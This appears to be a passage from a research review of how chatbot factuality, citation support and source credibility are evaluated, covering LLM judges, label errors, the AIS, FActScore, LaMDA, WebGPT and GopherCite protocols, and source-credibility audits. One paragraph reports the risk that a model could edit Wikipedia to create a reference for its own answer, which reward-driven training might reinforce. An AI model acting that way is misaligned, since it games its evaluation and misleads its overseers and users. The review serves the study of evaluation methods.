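Given these costs, many researchers now use LLM judges. Among papers that mention hallucination, Schmidtová and colleagues found one that used an LLM judge in 2023 and 40 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of hallucination papers that mention human evaluation grew, but their share fell. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a basic LLM judge was competitive with more specialised detectors.

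Researchers normally validate a model judge by refining its instructions on one part of a human-labelled set, then measuring how well its verdicts match the human labels on the rest. Wilde and colleagues did this with a judge that combines GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and can search the web. On about 300 new claims, its macro-F1 was 0.69. The published averages imply that it rejected more than a quarter of the claims the experts had accepted.

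Researchers can use such error rates to correct a judge's scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a raw score is generally biased because the judge makes errors in both directions. It estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, which is a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. If the judge wrongly rejects a share *a* of supported claims and wrongly accepts a share *b* of unsupported ones, then:

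true failure rate = (measured failure rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the figures from the earlier example, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 5%, which is correct.

The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If the 5% rate of wrongful rejection comes from 10 errors on 200 supported claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The corrected failure rate would then range from about 7% to less than 1%, even if *b* were known exactly.

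A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it checks. Suppose two models both fail on 5% of claims, but the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the first model's supported claims and 7% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more tersely. A correction that assumes 5% for both would put the second model's failure rate at 7.2% and wrongly rank it below the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to justify using one calibration set for several models. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can create a false ranking.

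*NewsBench* shows how far a calibration set can differ from ordinary use. Its judge rejected more than a quarter of the supported claims in the calibration set but flagged only 0.85% to 4.3% of all claims from four current chatbots. If it had rejected the chatbots' claims at the same rate, it would have flagged at least a quarter of them. The calibration claims were therefore probably much harder to judge than typical ones, and the judge's error rates on them cannot be used to correct the chatbots' scores.

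### When the human labels are wrong

Validation treats the human labels as correct, so an automated judge is marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with a mistaken label. Wilde and colleagues had a senior fact-checker review more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, the experts had marked as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

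The guidelines required raters to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true. Under that rule, the experts' labels for the ambiguous cases were correct and the judge's were wrong, however defensible its reasoning. So that 60% is not an estimate of how many human labels were wrong.

Label errors can change how checkers rank. Seo and colleagues found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) among the 1,749 items they collected, in addition to the 159 ambiguous items (9.1%). Before they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, ranked second of nine, ahead of OpenAI's o1. Afterwards, MiniCheck ranked fifth and o1 ranked second. All nine models scored higher on the cleaned data, but MiniCheck gained 7.8 points and o1 gained 12.7.

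Wrong labels also harm checkers trained on them. Chen and colleagues found that errors that depend on the item, as opposed to random ones, significantly hinder detectors. Human errors are probably of this kind. If raters tend to accept false claims in fluent answers, a checker trained on their labels can learn to do the same, and it will then score well against other labels from the same raters.

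The correction formula doesn't remove errors in the human labels, because it estimates the judge's mistakes by comparing its labels with those human labels. If the true failure rate is 5% but the human labels give 9.25%, a perfectly corrected judge will also give 9.25%.

One remedy is to recheck the labels that differ from the output of good automatic checkers. Seo and colleagues needed to inspect less than 20% of their items this way. Huang and colleagues did something similar with their own checker on two older benchmarks. The checker initially matched 84.6% of the labels in one and 82.0% in the other. After they re-examined the disagreements, its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% and 93.0%. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, because nobody rechecked the items on which the checker and the original label agreed, and both could have been wrong.

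Repeated corrections of this kind can also shift a benchmark's labels towards the tendencies of the models used to challenge them. Huang and colleagues plan to keep revising their labels, with AI agents deciding most disputes. They also plan to bring experts back to recheck the labels once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

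## Why support does not show that a claim is true

Even a rater who never makes a mistake can pass a false claim, because the source may be wrong. George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out in 1968. Suppose the rater's source misprints his birth year as 1940 instead of 1943. Under AIS, the answer "28" passes because it follows from the source, and the true answer, "25", fails.

Both labels are correct as judgments of support. A developer could use them to check whether the model read the page properly, but they would mislead a user who wants to know Harrison's age. Training on such labels may teach a model that already gives the right age to repeat the misprint.

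### How much accuracy depends on the sources

The share of claims that are true depends on three quantities:

share of true claims = s × q + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of claims that sources support, q is the share of supported claims that are true, and u is the share of unsupported claims that are true. A support score measures s but not q or u.

Suppose sources support 90% of a chatbot's claims, and 30% of the unsupported claims are true. If 99% of the supported claims are true, then 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 92% of all claims are true. If only 70% of the supported claims are true, the total falls to 66%, but the support score is still 90%.

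| Supported claims (%) | Supported claims that are true (%) | All claims that are true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99 | 92 |
| 90 | 70 | 66 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 99 | 85 |

A chatbot that relies on poor sources becomes only four points more accurate when its support score rises from 90% to 100%. A chatbot with better sources is still 15 points more accurate, although its support score of 80% would rank it last.

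The 30% is an assumption and may be too high, since Min and colleagues found support elsewhere on the web for only a tenth of the unsupported facts they rechecked. Using 10% instead would lower the first two totals by only two points each, because so few claims are unsupported. The value of q matters much more. If q were as low as u, a supported claim would be no more likely to be true than an unsupported one.

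GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA give a rough estimate of q under bad conditions. Raters working for Menick and colleagues found 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also plausible and supported, only 22.4 / 59.3 ≈ 38% of the plausible and supported answers would be truthful. For ordinary questions, q should be much higher.

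When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The page describes the plot correctly, and raters marked the answer as supported. GopherCite also concluded from a joke article about palm reading that the lines on your palm mean "you are a heartless pig", but raters marked that answer as neither supported nor plausible.

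### What the protocols ask about sources

None of the five main protocols produces a separate score for source quality, but their designers dealt with the matter in different ways.

Rashkin and colleagues state that source quality is "out of scope" for AIS. They assume that the source is a reference, and add that a working system may select its sources for trustworthiness. They also avoid absolute judgments about factuality, and say that evaluating it would require a measure of source quality alongside AIS. Under their account, a text can therefore have a high AIS score and still contain false claims.

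For FActScore, Min and colleagues decided which source to trust before any rating began. They argue that truthfulness should depend on a source that "end users consider to be trustworthy and reliable". They chose Wikipedia, and raters accepted it as correct. Because this choice is explicit, a reader who distrusts Wikipedia on some subject knows which scores to discount.

GopherCite's raters had to decide whether the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". This wording alone would let a rater reject a quotation from a dubious website, but Menick and colleagues hid the web address, described every quotation as coming from Wikipedia, and told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. The published instructions don't match the best-scoring versions of GopherCite, which quoted pages from across the web.

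In a separate comparison with answers from Reddit, raters could see web addresses and consider how reliable each page was likely to be, but they did not rate whether the source supported the answer. In the task where raters did judge support, they assumed that the source was correct.

Thoppilan and colleagues include source quality in their definition of LaMDA's groundedness score, which refers to "authoritative external sources", and they tell raters to focus on information that reliable sources can verify. Their only example is business hours from an official website. They do not explain how to recognise a reliable source on a harder question, and in practice raters check whether a claim matches the general consensus in search results.

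Another LaMDA measure, citation accuracy, is the share of replies that include a web address, out of all replies that make claims about the outside world other than well-known facts. LaMDA scored 65%. A link to an amateur website counts as much as a link to an official one. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that grounding a reply in known sources does not guarantee accuracy, but they argue that it lets users judge the reply by how reliable the source is and how faithfully the reply reproduces it.

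WebGPT's protocol comes closest to measuring source quality, because labelers rated the trustworthiness of the references. But Nakano and colleagues did not use these ratings in training. They later released 19,578 comparisons with the questions, quotations, answers and preference scores, but without the trust ratings, so other researchers cannot use the data to find out how often labelers distrusted a reference.

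### The same answer under five protocols

Suppose a user asks how old Harrison was when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A chatbot answers that he was 28 and cites a fan's blog that misprints his birth year as 1940. The last column gives the likely result if Wikipedia and most other websites had the same misprint.

| Protocol | What the rater does | Result | Result if the misprint were widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
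| AIS | Treats the blog as the reference | Pass | Pass |
| FActScore | Checks Wikipedia and ignores the blog | Fail (0%) | Pass (100%) |
| LaMDA's groundedness | Searches the web for a consensus | Fail | Pass |
| WebGPT | Rates the blog's trustworthiness, then compares the answer with another | Probably loses to an answer with a better reference | The same |
| GopherCite | Reads the quotation and assumes that the source is correct | Pass, unless the rater knows Harrison's age | The same |

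Under FActScore and LaMDA's groundedness, raters catch the error by comparing the claim with other evidence, not by noticing that the blog is a poor source. If the blog had printed the right year and the chatbot had answered "25", both protocols would have passed the answer, however careless the rest of the blog was. This is the right result for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is true, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on the chatbot's choice of sources in future.

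Conversely, a WebGPT labeler could mark a true claim as unsupported if the blog gave the right year but looked unreliable. The final preference would then mix the quality of the source with the usefulness of the answer, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

### Reasons for leaving source quality out

One reason to have raters judge support rather than accuracy is that they may agree about it more easily. Nakano and colleagues argue that researchers can specify a clearer procedure for judging whether sources support a claim than for judging whether it is accurate, and that this improves agreement. They don't extend this argument to source quality, and say only that they made difficult judgment calls about trustworthiness and don't expect everyone to agree with them. Their published agreement rate of 73% measures overall preference between answers, so it does not show how consistently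 labelers rated trust.

Some parts of source quality may be fairly easy to agree on. In the news study by Wilde and colleagues, experts agreed much more about what type of source an answer cited than about whether its claims were accurate. A page from a government or a newspaper can still be wrong. But raters could record the publisher, the date and whether the page reports its own research, even if they disagreed about an overall trust score.

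How far a source can be trusted depends on the claim. Menick and colleagues rightly reject a fixed list of approved sources, because even Wikipedia contains errors and biases and no list would cover every claim. Wikipedia's page on Red Bull is a good source for the company's slogan but a poor one for the claim that the drink gives people wings, so a single trust score for the page would be wrong for one of these claims. This is a reason to rate a source's trustworthiness in relation to each claim, as raters already do with support. Asking about both trust and support would take longer, but raters would already have the necessary text in front of them.

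Trust in a source can also depend on the reader. When Nakano and colleagues asked a version of WebGPT what a wedding looks like, 20 of its 64 answers contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on a specific culture other than American. An accurate page about American weddings may still be the wrong source for a reader in Vietnam. However, readers also disagree about whether evidence supports a claim, as the English- and Telugu-speaking raters did over the 50 states. Researchers handle those differences by training raters and reporting how much they agree, and they could do the same for source quality.

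A further reason is the wish to use one measure for many tasks. This applies mainly to AIS, which Rashkin and colleagues designed for that purpose. A user who asks for a summary has already chosen the article, so it is reasonable not to count the article's errors against the model. This is the most convincing of the three reasons, but it doesn't extend to systems that search for their own evidence, because choosing a good page is part of their task.

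Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT generally favoured reliable sources because of Bing's filtering and their own instructions, but they found that on TruthfulQA it sometimes supported its answers with quotes from "highly unreliable sources". For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They suspect this happened because these questions differed from the training questions. They recommend training on deliberately difficult questions and paying close attention to how labelers judge trustworthiness.

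The WebGPT team also had a practical reason for using only the final preference. Training the reward model to predict some of the labelers' other annotations as well did not significantly improve its predictions of which answer labelers would prefer. That is a fair reason to simplify the training, but a weaker one for leaving trust ratings out of an evaluation, because labelers can prefer a false answer.

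### Combining support and source quality later

A better defence is that researchers can measure support and source quality separately and combine them later, as Rashkin and colleagues intend when they call for complementary measures. If a newspaper retracts an article, researchers need to change only their rating of the article, since the support labels are still correct. Readers who disagree about the newspaper's reliability can use the same support labels with their own ratings.

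This works only if researchers know which source each claim relies on. The WebGPT release includes the quotations with their page titles and domain names, so researchers could still rate the sources. This would be harder with LaMDA's groundedness labels, because raters did not have to record the pages they used.

Researchers also need to combine the measures claim by claim. Suppose the cited sources support 90% of claims, and 80% of claims cite a good source. The share of claims that pass both tests could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. It is 80% if every unsupported claim also cites a poor source, and 70% if the two groups of failures do not overlap. Multiplying the averages gives 72%, but this is correct only if support and source quality are unrelated. They may well be related, because a website that states a popular misconception outright is easy to quote, while a more careful one may qualify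 the point so heavily that a rater hesitates to call it support.

Finally, a quality rating has to indicate how often claims from such sources are true. A trustworthiness score of four out of five does not give the value of q, which the formula needs in addition to the support score. To estimate q, researchers still have to check a sample of supported claims against stronger evidence, separately for sources of different quality.

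### When sources contradict each other

Two contradictory claims can each have a supporting source, though they cannot both be true. One chatbot might cite an encyclopedia and give Harrison's age as 25, while another cites the blog and gives it as 28. Both answers would pass an AIS check, and a researcher who saw only the scores would not know that the answers conflicted.

The problem remains even if a rater sees both sources. The evidence P in the AIS definition can consist of several passages, but the definition has no rule for passages that conflict, so "According to P, Harrison was 28" is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Under the FActScore formula, a knowledge base that contained both years of birth would support both, and a biography that stated both could score 100%.

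Min and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the knowledge base does not contradict itself. They suggest that researchers could extend the method to recent events with a collection of news articles, or to scientific findings with a collection of papers. Sources in both areas often disagree, so researchers would first have to decide which ones to believe, a judgment that using a trusted knowledge base was supposed to make unnecessary.

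Even a single document can contradict itself. The text of Rashkin and colleagues' paper dates George Harrison's *Wonderwall Music* to November 1968, but some of the paper's example conversations give July 2006, more than four years after his death. The later date is presumably a slip. A rater who had only those conversations as the source would have to accept it.

LaMDA's rule of following the general consensus makes sense for Harrison's date of birth, where one odd page shouldn't outweigh many good ones. It is riskier for disputed questions, even though raters could answer "not sure". Menick and colleagues warn that presenting a majority opinion as fact is a failure. They add that the usual majority vote among raters can make this worse, because it reduces several opinions to one.

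Often the best answer reports the disagreement, for example that most sources give 1943 but one gives 1940. Support checks can penalise such an answer, because a rater who has only the blog or only the encyclopedia will find half of it unsupported. The chatbot that repeats the blog's date without qualification passes a check against the blog. To reward the better answer, researchers would have to show raters all the relevant sources and tell them how to judge a claim that sources disagree.

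### When several sources are copies of one

Several pages with the same origin count as only one piece of evidence, which can make a large difference. Suppose that a typical website answers yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, and that a rater initially considers both answers equally likely. If three independent websites agree, the probability that they are right is:

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 98%

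If two of the websites copied the third, the probability that the claim is true is still only 80%, because the rater has in effect consulted one source. The rater often can't tell whether any copying took place. If there is an even chance that it did, the probability is about 86%, so most of the apparent gain from the extra websites disappears.

Shared errors can help reveal copying. Independent websites might each get Harrison's year of birth wrong, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong year. If several give 1940, they probably share an origin. A rater who simply counts pages would treat the repeated error as confirmation. Of the five protocols, LaMDA's is the most exposed to this mistake because it relies on consensus. AIS avoids it only because its raters do not judge whether the source is right.

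PerplexityAI repeated a mistaken Wikipedia sentence about Sajid Nadiadwala's awards. Min and colleagues found that the sentence cited a news article that did not support it. A user who compared the chatbot's answer with Wikipedia would have found that the two agreed, and that Wikipedia cited a source that seemed to confirm them. The user would have had to open the news article to discover the mistake.

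Copying can also make an opinion look like a fact. In another of their examples, PerplexityAI wrote that the achievements of the actor Chadwick Boseman would surely prove as heroic as those of the characters he had played. Wikipedia attributes this view to a journalist at *The Guardian*, but PerplexityAI left out the attribution. The source supports only the claim that the journalist held this opinion.

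Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If a model happened to do this, training that rewards well-supported answers would probably reinforce it. Their model, WebGPT, could only run searches and follow links, so they considered the risk from it very low. But a rater who checked only whether the page supported the claim could not detect such an edit.

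### When a source is out of date

A source can be accurate when published and wrong by the time someone relies on it. Thoppilan and colleagues use the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as an example of a fact that changes. LaMDA drafted a reply that gave Nadal's age as 31, then changed it to 35 after a search returned that figure. The search improved the answer at the time, but Nadal turned 40 in June 2026. The same search result would still support an answer of 35, even though that is now five years too low.

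The time t in the AIS definition only determines what a sentence means, and does not require the source to be current. If an old page gives Nadal's age but no publication date, a rater could easily accept "According to the page, Nadal is 35". If the page showed its date, a careful rater would see that it supports only a claim about the past. A page that gives Nadal's date of birth is safer, because raters using AIS may work out his current age from it.

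Some raters are told to accept outdated answers. When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT with answers from Reddit, they told raters to accept an answer if it had been accurate at any point in the previous ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current US president. The rule was meant to allow for when a question was asked, but it also prevented raters from marking down an answer for relying on an old page.

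A delay can also make a correct answer look wrong. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly gave Ford's share price as $14.24. A rater who looked up the price a month later would probably have found a different figure. GopherCite's evaluation had a related mismatch because the system could quote recent web pages while the reference answers came from the 2018 version of Wikipedia.

The rater needs to know when the page was published, when the model answered and whether the fact could have changed in between. A page from 2010 is recent enough to check Harrison's date of birth, but not Nadal's current age. Rating the publisher would not show whether a page is out of date, because even a reputable newspaper's old articles go out of date.

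## Studies that rate the sources as well

Some researchers check both whether a source supports a claim and whether the source is credible. To judge credibility, they rely on people who read the page, on language models, or on published ratings of whole websites.

### Specialists who judge claims and sources

Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertQA*, had specialists in 32 fields write questions from their own work and then judge the answers. Each specialist had formal training and at least three years of experience. The answers came from Bing Chat and five systems built on GPT-4, and each sentence counted as one claim. The specialists labelled several properties of each claim, including:

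- **Support:** the evidence supports the claim completely, supports it only partially or incompletely, or is missing.
- **Source reliability:** the evidence comes from a website the specialist considers "reliable", "somewhat reliable" or "not reliable at all".
- **Factuality:** five levels, from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect".

Because these labels all apply to the same claim, researchers can calculate how often supported claims are true, separately for reliable and unreliable websites.

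In medicine, about 35% of claims lacked complete support, and about 51% had evidence from websites that the specialists did not rate "reliable". The 51% includes websites they called "somewhat reliable", so it doesn't mean that half of the evidence was untrustworthy.

When GPT-4 had to supply web addresses from memory, it named plausible sites, such as nasa.gov for astronomy, but more than 60% of the time the page did not match the claim. Systems that searched a fixed copy of part of the web sometimes found poor sources, such as a blog comment for a question about breast cancer. Specialists rated sources as much more reliable when the systems used Google.

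In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The sourcing problems were missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, so the 31% figure measures how the assistants used their sources more than how good those sources were.

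### Weak sources behind readable answers

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weak sources make answers visibly worse, in which case an ordinary review of answer quality might be enough. The study used Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, while Iceland was preparing for a referendum on whether to resume accession talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the open web.

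Five paid social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They answered seven yes/no questions about each answer and could also flag any source it cited. They could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Editors had already approved the archive articles, so the students could flag those only as outdated.

The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 web answers (35%), mostly for being untrustworthy. The flags covered about 10% of all the web sources cited. The rate for archive answers was 6%, but the two rates are not comparable because the reasons for flagging differed. The fairer test compares web answers with and without a flagged source:

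| Reviewers' judgment of the web answer | With a flagged source (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 90 | 93 |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 73 | 83 |
| Has an appropriate scope | 90 | 95 |
| Contains no hallucinations | 84 | 92 |
| Uses relevant sources | 33 | 81 |
| Is publishable with minor edits | 47 | 81 |

The first four differences are not statistically significant, and Einarsson and colleagues conclude that fluency and topical fit do not indicate whether the sources are sound. That is slightly too strong, since answers with flagged sources scored lower on all four measures and a study of this size could miss a modest difference. Reviewers were much less willing to publish these answers, but the same person flagged the sources and said whether they would publish the answer, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

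The model answered the question in 91.5% of evaluations when it used web search and 48.5% when it used the archive. When the archive lacked material, the model usually reported this. Of the responses that answered the question, reviewers considered 87% publishable with the archive and 72% with web search. The archive seems to have produced better answers to fewer questions, although the two groups of answers covered different questions.

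Telling the model which sites to prefer had little effect. In a separate test, adding a list of trusted domains to the prompt raised the share of citations to those domains from 12% to 21%.

### Credible groundedness

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, combined support and source quality in one measure. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on health, climate change, US politics, local issues and the war in Ukraine, and put each one to four chat assistants in six wordings. Three wordings presented the user as wanting to check the claim, and three as believing it.

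A language model, Llama 3.3, split the answers into small factual claims and judged whether the cited pages supported each one. The website ratings came mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which covers about 8,000 domains. The researchers also classed government sites and research publications as credible. They then calculated two scores:

groundedness = (claims that any cited source supports) / (all claims checked)

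credible groundedness = (claims that a credible cited source supports) / (all claims checked)

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims. Its cited pages support 17 of them, and for 14 of those at least one supporting page is on a credible site. Groundedness is 85% and credible groundedness is 70%. The second score checks both support and credibility for each claim, so readers don't have to estimate how much unsupported claims and poor sources overlap.

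| Assistant | Groundedness (%) | Credible groundedness (%) | Supported by non-credible sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 77.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 1.4 |
| Perplexity | 86.0 | 81.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1 | 71.6 | 1.0 |

GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4o on groundedness but below it on credible groundedness. Its score is nine points lower on the second measure. Non-credible sources can account for only a small part of that drop, so most of it must come from claims supported only by sites with a middling rating or no rating. On local claims, its score fell from 82.7% to 63.9%. MBFC probably rates fewer local news sites, especially those not in English, so part of this drop may reflect missing ratings rather than poor sources.

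Some of the published scores don't fit the definition. Qwen Chat scored 77.3% for groundedness on health claims but 80.8% for credible groundedness. The second score shouldn't be higher, because any claim supported by a credible source is also supported by some source. The judging model checked each group of sources separately, so it may have found passages in the credible pages that it missed when it searched all the pages together. The average for credible groundedness may also exclude answers without credible sources. Either way, small differences between the two scores are hard to interpret.

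The averages for non-credible sources are low, but some cases were bad. In answers where Qwen Chat cited at least one such source, those sources supported about 60% of the claims. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets.

### Three ways a real citation can mislead

MBFC gives a website the same rating whatever the question. In their audit of about 761,000 citations, Seo and colleagues instead made the source rating depend on the subject. They use the term "verified misguidance" for citations to real, accessible sources that mislead in at least one of three ways:

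| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Share of citations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The answer misrepresents the source | A claim that the cited page does not contain | 30.6 |
| Suitability | The type of source is not credible enough for the subject | A personal blog cited on a medical question | 27.1 |
| Alignment | The purpose of the source conflicts with what the user needs | A promotional page cited on a factual question | 5.1 |

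GPT-4o-mini judged fidelity directly on a five-level scale. For the other two checks, it classified the question and the source, and predefined tables gave each combination a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure. Only 0.42% of citations failed all three checks, but the published shares that failed exactly one imply that about 47% passed all three.

The models with the most faithful citations often cited unsuitable sources. Claude Haiku failed on fidelity for 12.3% of citations and on suitability for 30.1%, while GPT-5 failed on fidelity for 42.3% and on suitability for 8.0%. Claude Haiku would therefore rank far ahead of GPT-5 if raters scored only fidelity, and far behind if they scored only suitability.

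Differences between providers accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability and 88% of the variation in fidelity. Seo and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the providers' search systems, which determine which pages a model receives. This is plausible, but providers also train and instruct their models differently, and the audit cannot separate these causes.

On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. A reader could not have told from the conclusion alone which answers had better evidence.

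The suitability score still applies to a type of source rather than a particular page, so a heart specialist's blog and an amateur's blog would get the same score on a medical question.

### How credible are the sources in AI Overviews?

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. They rated the sites that the summaries cited with PC1, a published score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

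The sites cited in the summaries averaged 0.732, and the sites on the same results pages averaged 0.611. However, the result depends on how much of the page the comparison includes. The researchers also compared the averages search by search:

| First-page links included | AI Overview sources | First-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
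| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews. These platforms lower the average credibility of the full page. On average, the sources in AI Overviews are slightly less credible than the top search result but considerably more credible than a first-page link picked at random.

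The result also depends on which rating is used. MBFC's ratings were also higher for the AI Overviews than for the full page, but PC1 is partly calculated from those ratings, so this is not independent confirmation. A score based on how news sites link to one another showed no significant difference. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier audit by Aral and colleagues that used MBFC and found AI Overview sources less credible than those in traditional search results. The two audits used different searches, so the type of question may explain the difference, or Google may have improved its sources since the earlier audit.

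The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to compare 98,020 claims from the summaries with the cited pages. It classified 7.0% as absent from those pages, 2.7% as contradicting a page, and 1.4% as having sources that disagreed with one another. The unrounded figures total 11.0%, but this may be too high because the researchers could not read social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the total would fall to about 5.3%. The quality of the sources was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims, so better sources alone would probably not remove the unsupported claims.

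### Reputable sources with the wrong details

Citing sources more often does not necessarily make a chatbot more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from same-day BBC articles in six languages. Software marked the answers against those articles, and nobody rated the cited sources.

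Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 84.7% of its answers, the lowest rate of the six chatbots, but had the third-highest accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time. Across all six, the rank correlation between citation frequency and accuracy was 0.31 (p = 0.54). Six chatbots are too few to rule out a real relationship, but counting citations would have been a poor way to choose among them.

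Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found no adequate source. In another 32.7%, it had used a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but chatbots answered from English-language sources that gave 10–12%.

A published rating might well class such a source as credible, and a support check would find that the answer matched it. The marking treats the BBC figure as correct, so the example shows that the chatbots missed the article in question, not that the English-language figure was false. The problem was most common in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, against 89–91% in the other languages. Answers to Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any other site.

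### What a website's rating leaves out

Published ratings are easy to apply to thousands of citations, but many sites have no rating. In the AI Overviews audit, 39.6% of the cited links and 51.4% of the first-page links had no PC1 score. One unrated site was nfl.com, the official site of America's National Football League and presumably a good source for its fixtures.

The credibility rate depends on how researchers treat unrated sites. Suppose an answer cites 100 pages, of which 60 are on rated sites, and 48 of those 60 are on sites rated credible. Leaving out the unrated pages gives a credibility rate of 80%, while counting them as failures gives 48%. Vykopal and colleagues leave unrated sites out when they calculate the share of credible citations. In credible groundedness, though, a claim fails if its only support is on an unrated site. The two measures can therefore differ even when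 the ratings are sound.

A single rating for a whole site also can't reflect differences between its pages. The Icelandic news site Vísir publishes its own reporting alongside opinion pieces by members of the public. In a national survey, 61% of respondents considered the site politically independent. The students flagged some of its pages as untrustworthy, all of them contributed opinion pieces. A list of approved sites would have had to either include these pieces or leave out Vísir's news reports too.

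Medical journals pose a similar problem, since the same journal may publish a clinical trial and a reader's letter. The review *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care* (2024) found two studies in which ranking articles by strength of evidence improved accuracy. The rankings considered study design and publication type as well as the journal. The other studies in the review made no such distinctions within a collection, so they treated a major guideline the same as a letter to the editor.

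### Rating individual pages

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates individual pages from 1 to 5 on each of eight criteria. It assesses only the sources, not whether they support the answer. Two graduate students graded 45 pages, and a language model then scored 3,996 cited sources from 12 AI and search systems. The last column shows how far the model's scores were from the students' average on those 45 pages.

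| Criterion | What earns a 5 | Model's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The page fully answers the question | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | Readers can verify the claims, ideally from primary sources | 0.37 |
| Neutrality | The tone is neutral and pushes no single agenda | 0.50 |
| Freshness | Someone has clearly kept the page up to date | 0.91 |
| Ownership | The owner and funding are clear | 0.54 |
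| Author | A named author has credentials that readers can check | 0.44 |
| Domain authority | The site has a long-standing good reputation | 0.41 |
| Layout | Adverts don't get in the way of reading | 0.46 |

Jin and colleagues' figures show that the model's ratings differed from the students' by more than half a point for relevance, ownership and especially freshness, which contradicts the paper's claim that the model stayed within half a point throughout. The model's worked examples also came from the same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages may be larger.

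Several of the criteria describe how easily a reader can check a page. This is useful, but it differs from accuracy, since an anonymous page with intrusive adverts can still be correct. One of the researchers works for Gensee, a company whose search tool came third in the ranking.

### Agreement, cost and political bias

Most of these studies provide little evidence on how far people agree about the quality of a source:

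| Study | Who judged the sources | Who judged support | Evidence of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | Specialists | The same specialists | The researchers agreed with over 85% of the labels for most properties in two fields |
| Einarsson and colleagues | Students with a background in European affairs | No separate rating | Two reviewers both flagged a source in only six answers, too few to measure |
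| Seo and colleagues | Language model, using tables that experts had checked | Language model | Alpha of at least 0.811 among people; kappa of 0.788–0.879 between model and people |
| Jin and colleagues | Two students, then a language model | Nobody | Average model errors of 0.37–0.91 points |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Mainly MBFC | Language model | No human check of the support labels in this study |
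| Xu and colleagues | Published PC1 scores | Language model | Kappa of 0.94 between two people on 100 support labels |

In *ExpertQA*, one specialist judged each claim, and the researchers then decided whether they agreed with that label. This procedure tends to raise agreement, so the agreement figure doesn't show whether two specialists in the same field would have agreed about a website.

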